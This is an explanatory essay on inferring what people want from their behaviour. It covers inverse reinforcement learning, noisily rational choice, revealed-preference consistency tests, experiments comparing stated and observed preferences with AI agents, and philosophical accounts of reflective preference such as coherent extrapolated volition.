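# Inferring what people want from what they do, and when the inferred model does better than the person

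## Behaviour, goals and the link between them

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. People do this to each other all day, mostly without noticing. Economists do it with purchases, and companies do it with clicks. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of social networks, which use a person's past behaviour to choose the stories and advertisements they see next. The inference is difficult because people make mistakes, and a mistake can produce the same behaviour as a goal. An observer who could tell mistakes from goals might serve the person's goals better than the person does.

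Someone makes one hot drink each morning in an office kitchen where tea and coffee are both free and always in stock. Over a few months, they have tea on about 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest. A colleague who offers to have the drink ready could copy this record and make tea on roughly three mornings in four, or could try to work out the reason for the pattern. Perhaps the person prefers tea and has coffee only when they are half asleep and reach for the wrong tin. Tea every morning would then suit them better than copying the record. But if they like an occasional change, it would be a small daily nuisance.

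### Policy, reward function and planner

The *learner* is whoever or whatever infers a person's goals from their behaviour, here the colleague and elsewhere a computer program. The person's *policy* is the rule for what they do in every situation, including situations that have not come up yet. A *reward function* represents what the person wants by giving outcomes numerical scores, for instance 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. The *planner* is whatever turns those goals into actions, including the person's biases and limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as p(R) = π, meaning that the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π.

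Given scores of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, a flawless planner chooses tea every morning, while a sleepy planner chooses it on most mornings. The learner observes only these choices, and it cannot tell from them alone whether choosing coffee was a goal or a mistake. It therefore needs some assumption about the planner before it can infer anything about the scores.

Copying avoids this difficulty. A learner that imitates needs only the policy, and with enough mornings on record it can get the policy nearly right. Armstrong and Mindermann say a reward function is often worth the extra trouble when the learner must do better than the person, when it must apply what it has learned in a new environment, and when people need to be able to interpret it. Suppose the office moves to a building where the machine makes only cocoa and green tea. The old record includes neither, but a learner with a guess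 about what the person likes in a drink (caffeine, say, or a lack of bitterness) can still choose. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used reward functions of this sort, which are weighted sums of known features. Their example was driving, where it is hard to specify by hand exactly how a driver should trade off different considerations.

An advantage of imitation is that a faithful copy of the person, mistakes included, does about as well as the person. A learner that infers the wrong reward function and pursues it competently can do much worse.

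### Economics, psychology and machine learning

Economists first built utility theory in the 1870s on feelings of pleasure and pain. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces how later economists tried to base it on things they could observe. Paul Samuelson went furthest in 1938, proposing to start again from choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that a consumer who chooses one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the chosen bundle. A person's *revealed preference* is the ranking of options implied by their actual choices.

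Taken strictly, this approach cannot treat any choice as a mistake. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that someone whose choices reveal a preference for tea over coffee should never reveal the opposite preference. The person in the office kitchen breaks that condition the first time they switch drinks, even if they took the coffee by accident. And if preference is just choice, no learner could choose better than the person does, judged by the person's own preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in defining preferences this way, and a psychological reading of preference now appears to dominate in both economics and psychology.

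Psychologists approached the problem by asking how ordinary observers read goals into movements. Babies seem to do it before they can talk. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, infants of six to twelve months expected even a simple moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the idea into a calculation. The observer has a model of how a goal, in a given environment, produces actions. Running that model backwards with Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

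P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right measures how well a goal would explain the actions, and the second measures how plausible the goal was before the observer saw them.

To find out whether people reason like this, the researchers showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the direct route to goal B ran through a gap in a wall. When the dot went round the wall instead, participants rated B less likely, since a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut. When the wall was solid, the same detour did not lower their ratings of B. The best version of the model, which allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, correlated 0.97 with participants' ratings.

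This is weaker support than it seems, because a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96, ahead of a version of inverse planning with a single fixed goal, at 0.82. The best model differed from the crude rule on a small set of trials in which the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. On those trials, participants took the earlier route into account, as the best model did. These figures measure agreement with human observers, so the experiment is evidence about how people infer goals but does not show how often they are right about real people.

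By then, computer scientists had posed the problem for machines. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function. Russell (1998) raised the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) offered three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and proposed using it to let a machine acquire a skill from a demonstrator and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

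They also ran into a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions fits any one observed policy. If every drink scores zero, for example, any choice is optimal. To choose among these reward functions, they favoured those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This method selects a reward function, but not necessarily the true one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

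The office kitchen example shows a different weakness, which comes from assuming that behaviour is optimal. If the scores depend only on the drink, an optimal person has the higher-scoring drink every morning, and switches between tea and coffee only when their scores are equal. So a learner that assumes optimal behaviour has to conclude that someone who picks tea 73% of the time does not care which drink they have.

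### Noisily rational choice

The usual fix is to assume that people err at random and make serious errors less often than minor ones. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) developed a method of this kind in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for noisy, imperfect records of real driving and navigation. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it has mostly replaced the earlier approach.

*Noisily rational choice* means choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where exp is the exponential function. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option, and a higher β means fewer errors. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person never errs. For two drinks the rule comes to this:

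P(tea) = exp(β × value of tea) / [exp(β × value of tea) + exp(β × value of coffee)]

Dividing top and bottom by the first term leaves a version with only the difference in value:

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of tea − value of coffee)))

With tea worth 1, coffee worth 0 and β = 1, the probability of choosing tea is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. On this account, the person in the kitchen prefers tea and chooses coffee by mistake on 27% of mornings. If the difference in value were 5, the mistakes would fall below 1%.

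A learner can use the same rule in reverse to infer what a person prefers from what they choose. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that the person values tea 1 point above coffee or coffee 1 point above tea. Before seeing any choices, it gives them even odds, and it assumes β = 1. The probability of choosing tea is 0.731 if the person prefers tea and 0.269 if they prefer coffee, so each choice of tea multiplies the odds of a tea preference by 0.731 / 0.269, or about 2.72. The odds are 2.7 to 1 (73%) after one tea, 7.4 to 1 (88%) after two and 20 to 1 (95%) after three. A coffee on the fourth morning would divide the odds by the same factor, returning the probability of a tea preference to 88%.

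How much three teas prove depends on β. The value difference in this table stays at 1 throughout.

| β | Chance of choosing the better drink on one morning | Probability of a tea preference after three teas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

Choices alone do not reveal β, because only the product of β and the value difference enters the formula. A steady person with a mild preference and an erratic person with a strong one can produce the same record of choices. The maze experiment showed a related trade-off. The model with one fixed goal could explain a detour only as noise and matched participants best at β = 0.5, while the model with changing goals matched them best at β = 2. Behaviour that looks like error under a simple model of someone's goals may be sensible under a richer one, which is the colleague's worry about the person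 who likes a change.

The formula also covers only *random error*, which varies from one occasion to the next and averages out. *Systematic error* does not average out, because it recurs in the same direction. Suppose the person prefers coffee, but the tea tin is at the front of the shelf and the person, still sleepy, grabs it nearly every time. After three teas, the learner is 95% confident that the person prefers tea, and a longer record mostly makes it more confident in that wrong answer. Evans and colleagues give a more serious example, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

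### Three senses of outperforming the person

A claim that a model does better than the person it learned from has no definite meaning without a stated standard. Three standards are easy to confuse here.

- The model may predict an external outcome more accurately. Say the person expects to sleep well after a late coffee, and a model with months of sleep records forecasts a bad night. The standard is what happens that night, and nobody's goals come into it.
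- The model may choose better by the person's own goals. The standard is the person's reward function or, on a more demanding reading, the person's reflective preference, meaning what the person would want with better information and careful thought. The measure is the *reward shortfall*, the value lost by not acting optimally. (Machine-learning papers call this "regret", though nobody need feel any.) In the worked example the person picks the worse drink on 27% of mornings and so loses 0.27 points a morning on average. A learner that has seen three teas and serves tea from then on has a 5% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of about 0.05 points a morning, provided that its assumptions about β and the possible values hold.
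- The model may predict the person's later verdict more accurately. The standard is *felt regret*, a person's later judgement that a different choice would have been better. The model's competitor is the person's *self-forecast*, an advance prediction of how the person will later feel about the choice.

A model can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. The sleep model may correctly predict a bad night and still give poor advice if the person would gladly trade an hour of sleep for a clear head in a late meeting. A learner that serves tea every morning may suit the person's goals very well but be unable to predict how the person will feel about it at noon, because people sometimes regret good choices that turned out badly. Conversely, a model could perfectly predict that the person will grumble after every coffee, but the grumbling might be a habit that has little to do with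 which drink was better.

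## What choices reveal about preferences

An observer learns more from a purchase than from a free drink, because the prices show what else the buyer could have had. If the person from the office kitchen is buying tea and coffee for home and chooses basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they reveal a preference for A. The preference is strict if B cost less, since they could have bought B and spent the change on more of something they like. If they also reveal a preference for B over C, they indirectly reveal one for A over C.

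### The consistency test

Economists check such records against the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, which forbids loops. If someone's purchases reveal a preference for A over C, directly or through a chain, that person must never buy C when A would have cost strictly less. Samuelson's weak axiom compares baskets only in pairs, while GARP follows chains of any length. GARP also allows two baskets to be equally good. These two weeks of shopping break the rule:

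| Week | Prices (tea, coffee) | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1, £2 | 2 teas, 4 coffees | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2, £1 | 4 teas, 2 coffees | £10 | £8 |

The shopper's choices reveal a strict preference for the basket with more coffee in week 1 and for the basket with more tea in week 2. No fixed ranking of baskets that treats more of either good as better can fit both choices.

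Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that loops are the only thing that can go wrong, and Hal Varian gave the test its modern form in 1982. If a record of purchases satisfies GARP, then some utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function) explains every purchase in it, and that function always rises when the buyer gets more. The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) goes through a set of inequalities, one for each ordered pair of purchases s and t:

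U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s minus cost of basket t, at the prices of week t)

U is the value of a basket, and λ is a positive number, roughly the value of an extra pound that week. A record passes if some values of U and λ satisfy all the inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. For the shopper above, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

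The test has to assume that more is better. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any record of choices could have come from a person who is indifferent between all baskets. Economists thus face a version of the degeneracy problem that Ng and Russell describe.

Real shoppers are often slightly inconsistent, so economists also measure how inconsistent they are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk so that the contradictions disappear. For this shopper it is 0.8, because the other basket cost £8 each week and is no longer strictly cheaper than the budget once the £10 budgets shrink to £8. Another measure is the money a trader could extract from the shopper. The trader could buy each basket in the week it cost £8 and sell it to the shopper in the week they paid £10, making £4 from the shopper's £20 of spending.

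### What a pass establishes

A second shopper with the same prices and budget buys 4 teas and 3 coffees in week 1 and 3 teas and 4 coffees in week 2. Each basket costs £10 in the week they buy it and would have cost £11 in the other week. The shopper could not afford either basket in the week they chose the other, so the record contains no loop and passes. With both λs set to 1, the inequalities require only that the values of the two baskets differ by no more than 1. The shopper may prefer the first basket, the second, or neither. If a friend offered to bring them one of the baskets for free, a learner with this record could not determine which one to bring. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes more generally that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of purchases.

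The test is also easy to pass. At these prices, someone who split the £10 at random each week would pass about eight times in nine. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a two-good example in which 82% of all possible pairs of choices pass, and adding a third good raises the share to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and enough variation in prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A loop needs at least one basket weighted towards goods that were relatively cheap on some other occasion, and with many goods, nearly every way of dividing a budget spreads it too thinly for that. Passing the test with purchases from a supermarket that stocks thousands of products is therefore weak evidence that the shopper was maximising anything.

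Some economists read the efficiency index as a measure of how well a person makes decisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that reading in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They compared 24 months of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases with 22 investment choices the same customer made in an experiment. People who were consistent in the supermarket were no more likely to be consistent in the experiment. Among 302 other customers, scores on three experimental tasks did correlate moderately with one another. So if a learner estimates how error-prone someone is (the β of noisily rational choice) from their investments, there is little reason to apply the same number to their groceries.

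### Beliefs, unnoticed options and reasons

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, separate three assumptions that economists usually make together: that the person sees the options as they are, that they choose as if maximising some ranking, and that they have this ranking in mind as their actual preference. Testing whether a person's choices are consistent checks only the second assumption.

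Their examples show how the other two can fail. Someone receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and picks A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person never read the files and likes whatever is on top. In a more extreme case, a person has clear desires and systematically acts to satisfy them as little as possible, perhaps because of some rule of thumb. That person's choices are perfectly consistent, but they reveal the reverse of the person's actual preferences.

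Mistakes about the world cause the same problem. If the person in the office kitchen takes tea because they wrongly believe the coffee is stale, they will look like someone who prefers tea. If they have never noticed the green tea behind the tins, a learner that lists it as available will count each morning's choice as a rejection of it. Other preferences are never revealed because the person never faces the relevant choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which considers revealed preferences as a target for AI systems, observes that they give reliable information only about choices people face in real life.

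In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think they should do, and describe what they actually do (passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, his argument depends on separating the motives of narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment.

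Suppose there is one spoonful of coffee left and someone takes tea. They may like tea better. They may enjoy seeing a colleague get the coffee, which is sympathy. Or they may want the coffee but leave it because they had the last one yesterday and think it's fair to let a colleague have this one, which is commitment. The recorded choice is tea in each case, but only someone who likes tea better would want it again tomorrow when the coffee tin is full.

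A defender of revealed preference can answer that "preference" should mean a person's ranking of options all things considered, including fairness. Choices are then decent evidence of preference, provided the observer also knows what the person believed. But the ranking no longer measures how well off the person is. A learner that maximises it might keep leaving the coffee for the colleague, which could be right, but it would be a mistake to infer that the person enjoys tea.

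Sen (1993) later objected to the test itself, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of Sen's examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small. When the host adds a large slice, the guest switches to the medium. The guest has consistently followed the rule "don't take the biggest", but someone who looked only at the slices would conclude that the guest had reversed a preference because of an option they did not take.

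Critics reply that the example ignores whether a slice is the biggest on the plate, which matters to the guest. The medium slice is the biggest in one case and not in the other, so a proper description would treat these as different options and the reversal would disappear. That seems right about the guest, but an observer who may add any feature to the description can make any behaviour consistent, since no two occasions are exactly alike. Sen's argument still holds on this point, because somebody has to decide which features count and the choices alone do not determine that.

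### Choosing against telling

A learner could also ask people what they want. Economists call the answers *stated preferences*. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared stated preferences with observed choices as sources of information. Their 267 subjects first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The subjects could look back at their choices as they wrote, and the agents' decisions could determine their bonus, so they had reason to write useful instructions. For each subject, the researchers gave one agent the 13 choices and another the written instructions. Both agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Each then predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new pairs.

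The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, the agent with the instructions 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the subject 65%. Two observed choices were enough to match the instructions, but they had to come from the harder problems, because nearly everyone answers the easy ones alike. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the result does not seem to depend on any special skill of the language model.

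Results varied considerably around these averages. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects also chose which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.133). Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that they misjudged how well the agents would do.

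All these figures measure agreement with the subject's later choices. Ellis and Huang did not ask whether subjects endorsed those choices. If someone wrote "take the safer option", meant it, and then gambled on impulse, their instructions would be scored as wrong, and an agent that had learned the impulse would score better. The 74% figure also doesn't show how much of a preference the agent missed. If someone picks the better option only 73% of the time, like the tea drinker with β = 1, even a learner that knew their preference perfectly would match only 73% of their choices.

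### Not knowing, or describing badly

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between what people say and what they choose. The researchers made up 16 work emails that varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs and said which of the two they would rather have an AI draft. They then ranked the four factors by importance. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. Effort had the strongest correlation, at about 0.6.

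Lai and colleagues conclude that people cannot accurately perceive what drives their own preferences. They suggest that urgent emails come to mind easily because they are stressful, and that asking for help with a deadline sounds more professional than admitting a wish to avoid effort. A prediction rule that weighted the factors by their stated rankings was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for one that weighted them equally and 61.3% for one that weighted them by the observed pattern.

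The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Participants ranked effort almost level with urgency, at an average of 2.18, but the stated rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The winning rule's weights came from the same 750 comparisons used to test it, which inflates its measured accuracy. A factor can also matter without showing up in an average, as would happen if urgency made people want help with routine replies but prefer to write unusual ones themselves. The data trend in that direction, but the effect is not statistically significant. The choices were also hypothetical, so they show what people say they would pick rather than what they do with a real inbox.

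Both experiments show that people do poorly at identifying the general rule behind a hundred of their own decisions. They do not show that people are wrong about what they want in a particular case, such as which of two emails they would hand over, because both experiments treat those choices as correct.

Ellis and Huang have some evidence that the difficulty lies in describing preferences. They gave Claude each subject's 13 choices and had it write the instructions. An agent working from those instructions scored 73%, about as well as one given the choices themselves, so a written description can carry the information. The subjects' own instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. Writing a good description is hard even for a machine. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote instructions from the choices, they worked no better than the subjects' own, although it predicted well from Claude's.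 Still, Claude inferred its descriptions from the choices, so its success does not prove that the subjects knew the rule and were only unable to put it into words.

Some of them may not have followed a simple rule. Several of the lottery problems tested for a well-known inconsistency. A person might choose a smaller prize for certain over an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second problem divides both chances by four, which should not change the choice under the standard theory of rational choice. For each reversal of this general kind, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these subjects have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Another possible explanation is that their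 preferences were less settled. On balance, the two studies give more support to the view that people describe their preferences badly than to the view that they don't know them, at least for particular choices between options they can see.

A learner with both the choices and the instructions has to decide what to do when they disagree. The two Claude agents, each given one of these sources, made different predictions in 25% of cases. Given their overall scores, the agent with the choices must have been right in roughly 56% of those disagreements and the agent with the instructions in 44%. When the researchers gave a single agent both sources, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of the conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Measured against later choices, Claude favored the less accurate source. But later choices are a poor standard for someone like the daily smoker who wishes to quit. Every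 cigarette counts as evidence that they want to smoke, and the learner's only evidence to the contrary may be what they say.

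## What a person would want on reflection

A smoker who wishes to quit wants the next cigarette and also wants to stop wanting it. A learner could give the smoker something they want by serving either desire. People who favor the wish to quit usually appeal to *reflective preference*, meaning what a person would want, or endorse wanting, if they were better informed and thought carefully. By this standard, a learner does better than the person when its choices are closer to the person's reflective preference than the person's own choices are. This assumes that people have such preferences, which some philosophers and economists doubt.

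### From the diamond to harder cases

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend to hand it to him, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though his decision is to take box A.

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing over box A would not help Fred. Fred would feel disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B (felt regret). His goal was to get the diamond, and he asked for box A only because he guessed it was there. And he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. These are different standards, but they agree in this case, so nobody has to decide which one matters.

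These standards can disagree when information changes what someone cares about. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. If nobody tells him, he may never be disappointed or regret the time he spent on Doggo, although an informed Alfred would have wanted something else. One could still say that his deeper goal, the happiness of a creature that can feel, stays the same throughout, like Fred's wish for the diamond.

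That is harder to say about another of Yudkowsky's cases. Fred decides to murder a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is that he hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. That seems right, but reaching that conclusion takes more than correcting a factual mistake. The observer has to imagine Fred with less hatred and the same moral beliefs, but could equally imagine him with the same hatred and fewer scruples. Yudkowsky chooses the first because Fred himself wants to become that person.

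### Three versions of reflective preference

One version corrects the person's beliefs and reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing whether each desire would survive repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts. On either account, Fred should take box B. The smoker's case is harder, since someone can know all about lung disease and still want a cigarette.

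Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" suggests a version that fits the smoker better. Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. On this view, a reflective preference is the desire that the person wants to act on. This doesn't help with the boxes, because Fred doesn't object to his desire for box A until he learns what is in it. The view also needs a reason why a desire about another desire should count for more, since a smoker may want to want to quit mainly because their relatives nag them.

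*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) defines what is good for a person by the advice an idealized version of them would give. The idealized version of a person A, called A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of their own body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. This can differ from what A+ wants for themselves. For example, A+ is already fully informed, but may well want A to seek more information.

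Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear liquids. Given both facts, he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. A similar adviser who knew how the smoker's last four attempts to quit went might suggest cutting down first, which neither of the smoker's own desires includes.

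### The argument for serving it

Someone who thinks a learner should serve reflective preference can argue from four premises.

1. People sometimes choose things that do not serve what they want, because of false beliefs or poor reasoning.
2. There is a definite answer to what a person would want for themselves without those faults.
3. That answer has authority for the actual person, because it describes their own good and not somebody else's.
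4. A learner can sometimes find the answer more reliably than the person can.

It follows that when a person's choices conflict with their reflective preference, a learner meant to help them should serve the reflective preference.

The safest of these premises is that people make mistakes. Even *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), which rejects most claims in economics that people have made a mistake, accepts some of them. For example, in some retail energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product, and customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less.

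The philosopher David Enoch raised a subtler doubt about correcting people's desires in a 2005 passage, which Gwern's outline of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*, reproduces. We make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check the battery. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, it is unclear why it should matter whether the desire is well informed.

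Railton answers that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the liquids good for him. Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts, as a working watch reflects the time. A learner could therefore study dehydration directly, without simulating a perfect Lonnie. Railton's answer does not completely meet Enoch's objection, because Lonnie-Plus's reactions still seem to determine which facts about Lonnie matter and how much.

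### Whether one informed self can compare all lives

The premise that there is a definite answer has attracted the most criticism. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Gwern's outline presents the argument as a dilemma about how the ideal adviser could learn what each possible life is like. If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, it soon knows too much to live the next life as the ordinary person would. If it forgets each life before starting another, it judges each from a different point of view, and the judgements may contradict one another.

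Connie Rosati's 1995 objection concerns the adviser's personality. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to model because the choice doesn't change the eater's tastes. But someone deciding whether to spend their life being attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

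The order in which the adviser learns things may matter too. A year in a monastery followed by a year on a trading floor might leave someone with different priorities from the same two years in reverse. Railton suggests that we are fairly confident about how small changes in belief would change someone's desires, and that a long series of small changes might lead to A+. He concedes that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, and calls that "a big 'if'".

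Defenders can require less of the adviser. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who must never err, a standard no method of judging could meet. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, in another 2006 thesis, denies that the adviser has to live a life to judge it, since knowing enough facts about it could suffice. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an adviser who knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing.

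They can also accept that some lives can't be ranked against each other. If half of a person's possible informed selves would recommend becoming a nurse and the other half a carpenter, perhaps neither life is better for that person. Railton allows for several equally good options. This is reasonable, but it weakens the premise, because there may be a definite answer to whether Lonnie should drink milk but not to which career he should choose.

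The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a related problem about choices real people face. Paul argues that becoming a parent can be transformative because nobody can know beforehand what it will be like for them, and because it may change what they care about. So a person who tries to decide by imagining life as a parent lacks the information they most need, and thinking harder will not supply it.

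A learner might supply part of what is missing by using records of many thousands of parents to estimate how satisfied this one will be, much as Tupa's adviser judges a life from the facts about it. The change in values is harder to handle. Someone might value quiet and freedom now but, as a parent, value the child far more. Accurate forecasts of both lives would not determine which set of values to judge them by, unless the later self has some special authority. Paul suggests that people can decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. A person can have that preference in advance, so a learner could respect it, but it isn't a prediction that one life is better than the other.

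### Whether the advice has authority

Rosati also attacks the premise about authority. On this view, a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* presents a similar requirement as the intuition behind desire-based theories. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. Their ideal adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand fully how this makes them feel. But the actual person may lack empathy and not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want. Norlin compares this person to a chocolate-hater, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like them to.

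Railton's version has some protection against this, because the adviser must recommend what to want in the actual person's position. An adviser who had come to love chocolate could still tell the chocolate-hater to order something else. But Railton admits that the adviser may find it psychologically impossible to set their new desires aside completely, and compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures.

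Beaulieu (1997) gives Rosati another reply by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the blunt friend would like to be kinder, the adviser who recommends tact is appealing to something the friend already cares about. If the friend has no such wish, it is hard to see tact as something they want on reflection, however much their friends would welcome it.

Yudkowsky treats the problem as a matter of degree and proposes three rough measures:

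- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, they would find the conclusion incomprehensible.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the conclusion is.
- *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts themselves, as someone would who rejects a banana when they get one and complains when they don't.

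Fred's preference for box B is at a short distance, and Yudkowsky puts Fred's preference not to kill Steve at a medium one. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life a helpful person should not go beyond the point where a friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such extrapolation and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. The essay's main proposal is a much more ambitious one, for an extremely powerful AI that would act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated selves share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes these selves as knowing everything the AI knows and having better self-control or more ability to change themselves.

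Yudkowsky wants the AI to need much better evidence before it steers people towards something than before it prevents something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation of what people would want is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

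This policy also limits when we can assume that a learner can find the answer more reliably than the person. A learner that knows where the diamond is has an obvious advantage over Fred. But when the inferred wish is far from what the person wants now, nobody can check whether the learner has worked out what the person would want or made something up.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

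So far the critics have mostly questioned what happens to preferences as information increases. Many psychologists have a more basic doubt about whether people have settled preferences to begin with. They have evidence that people often construct a preference as they choose, from whatever the situation brings to mind.

Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students said, for a range of prices, whether they would rather have a coffee mug or the money. Others were given the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The usual explanation is that losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one. It's hard to believe that this difference justifies doubling the price, but as Infante and colleagues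 point out, we still can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

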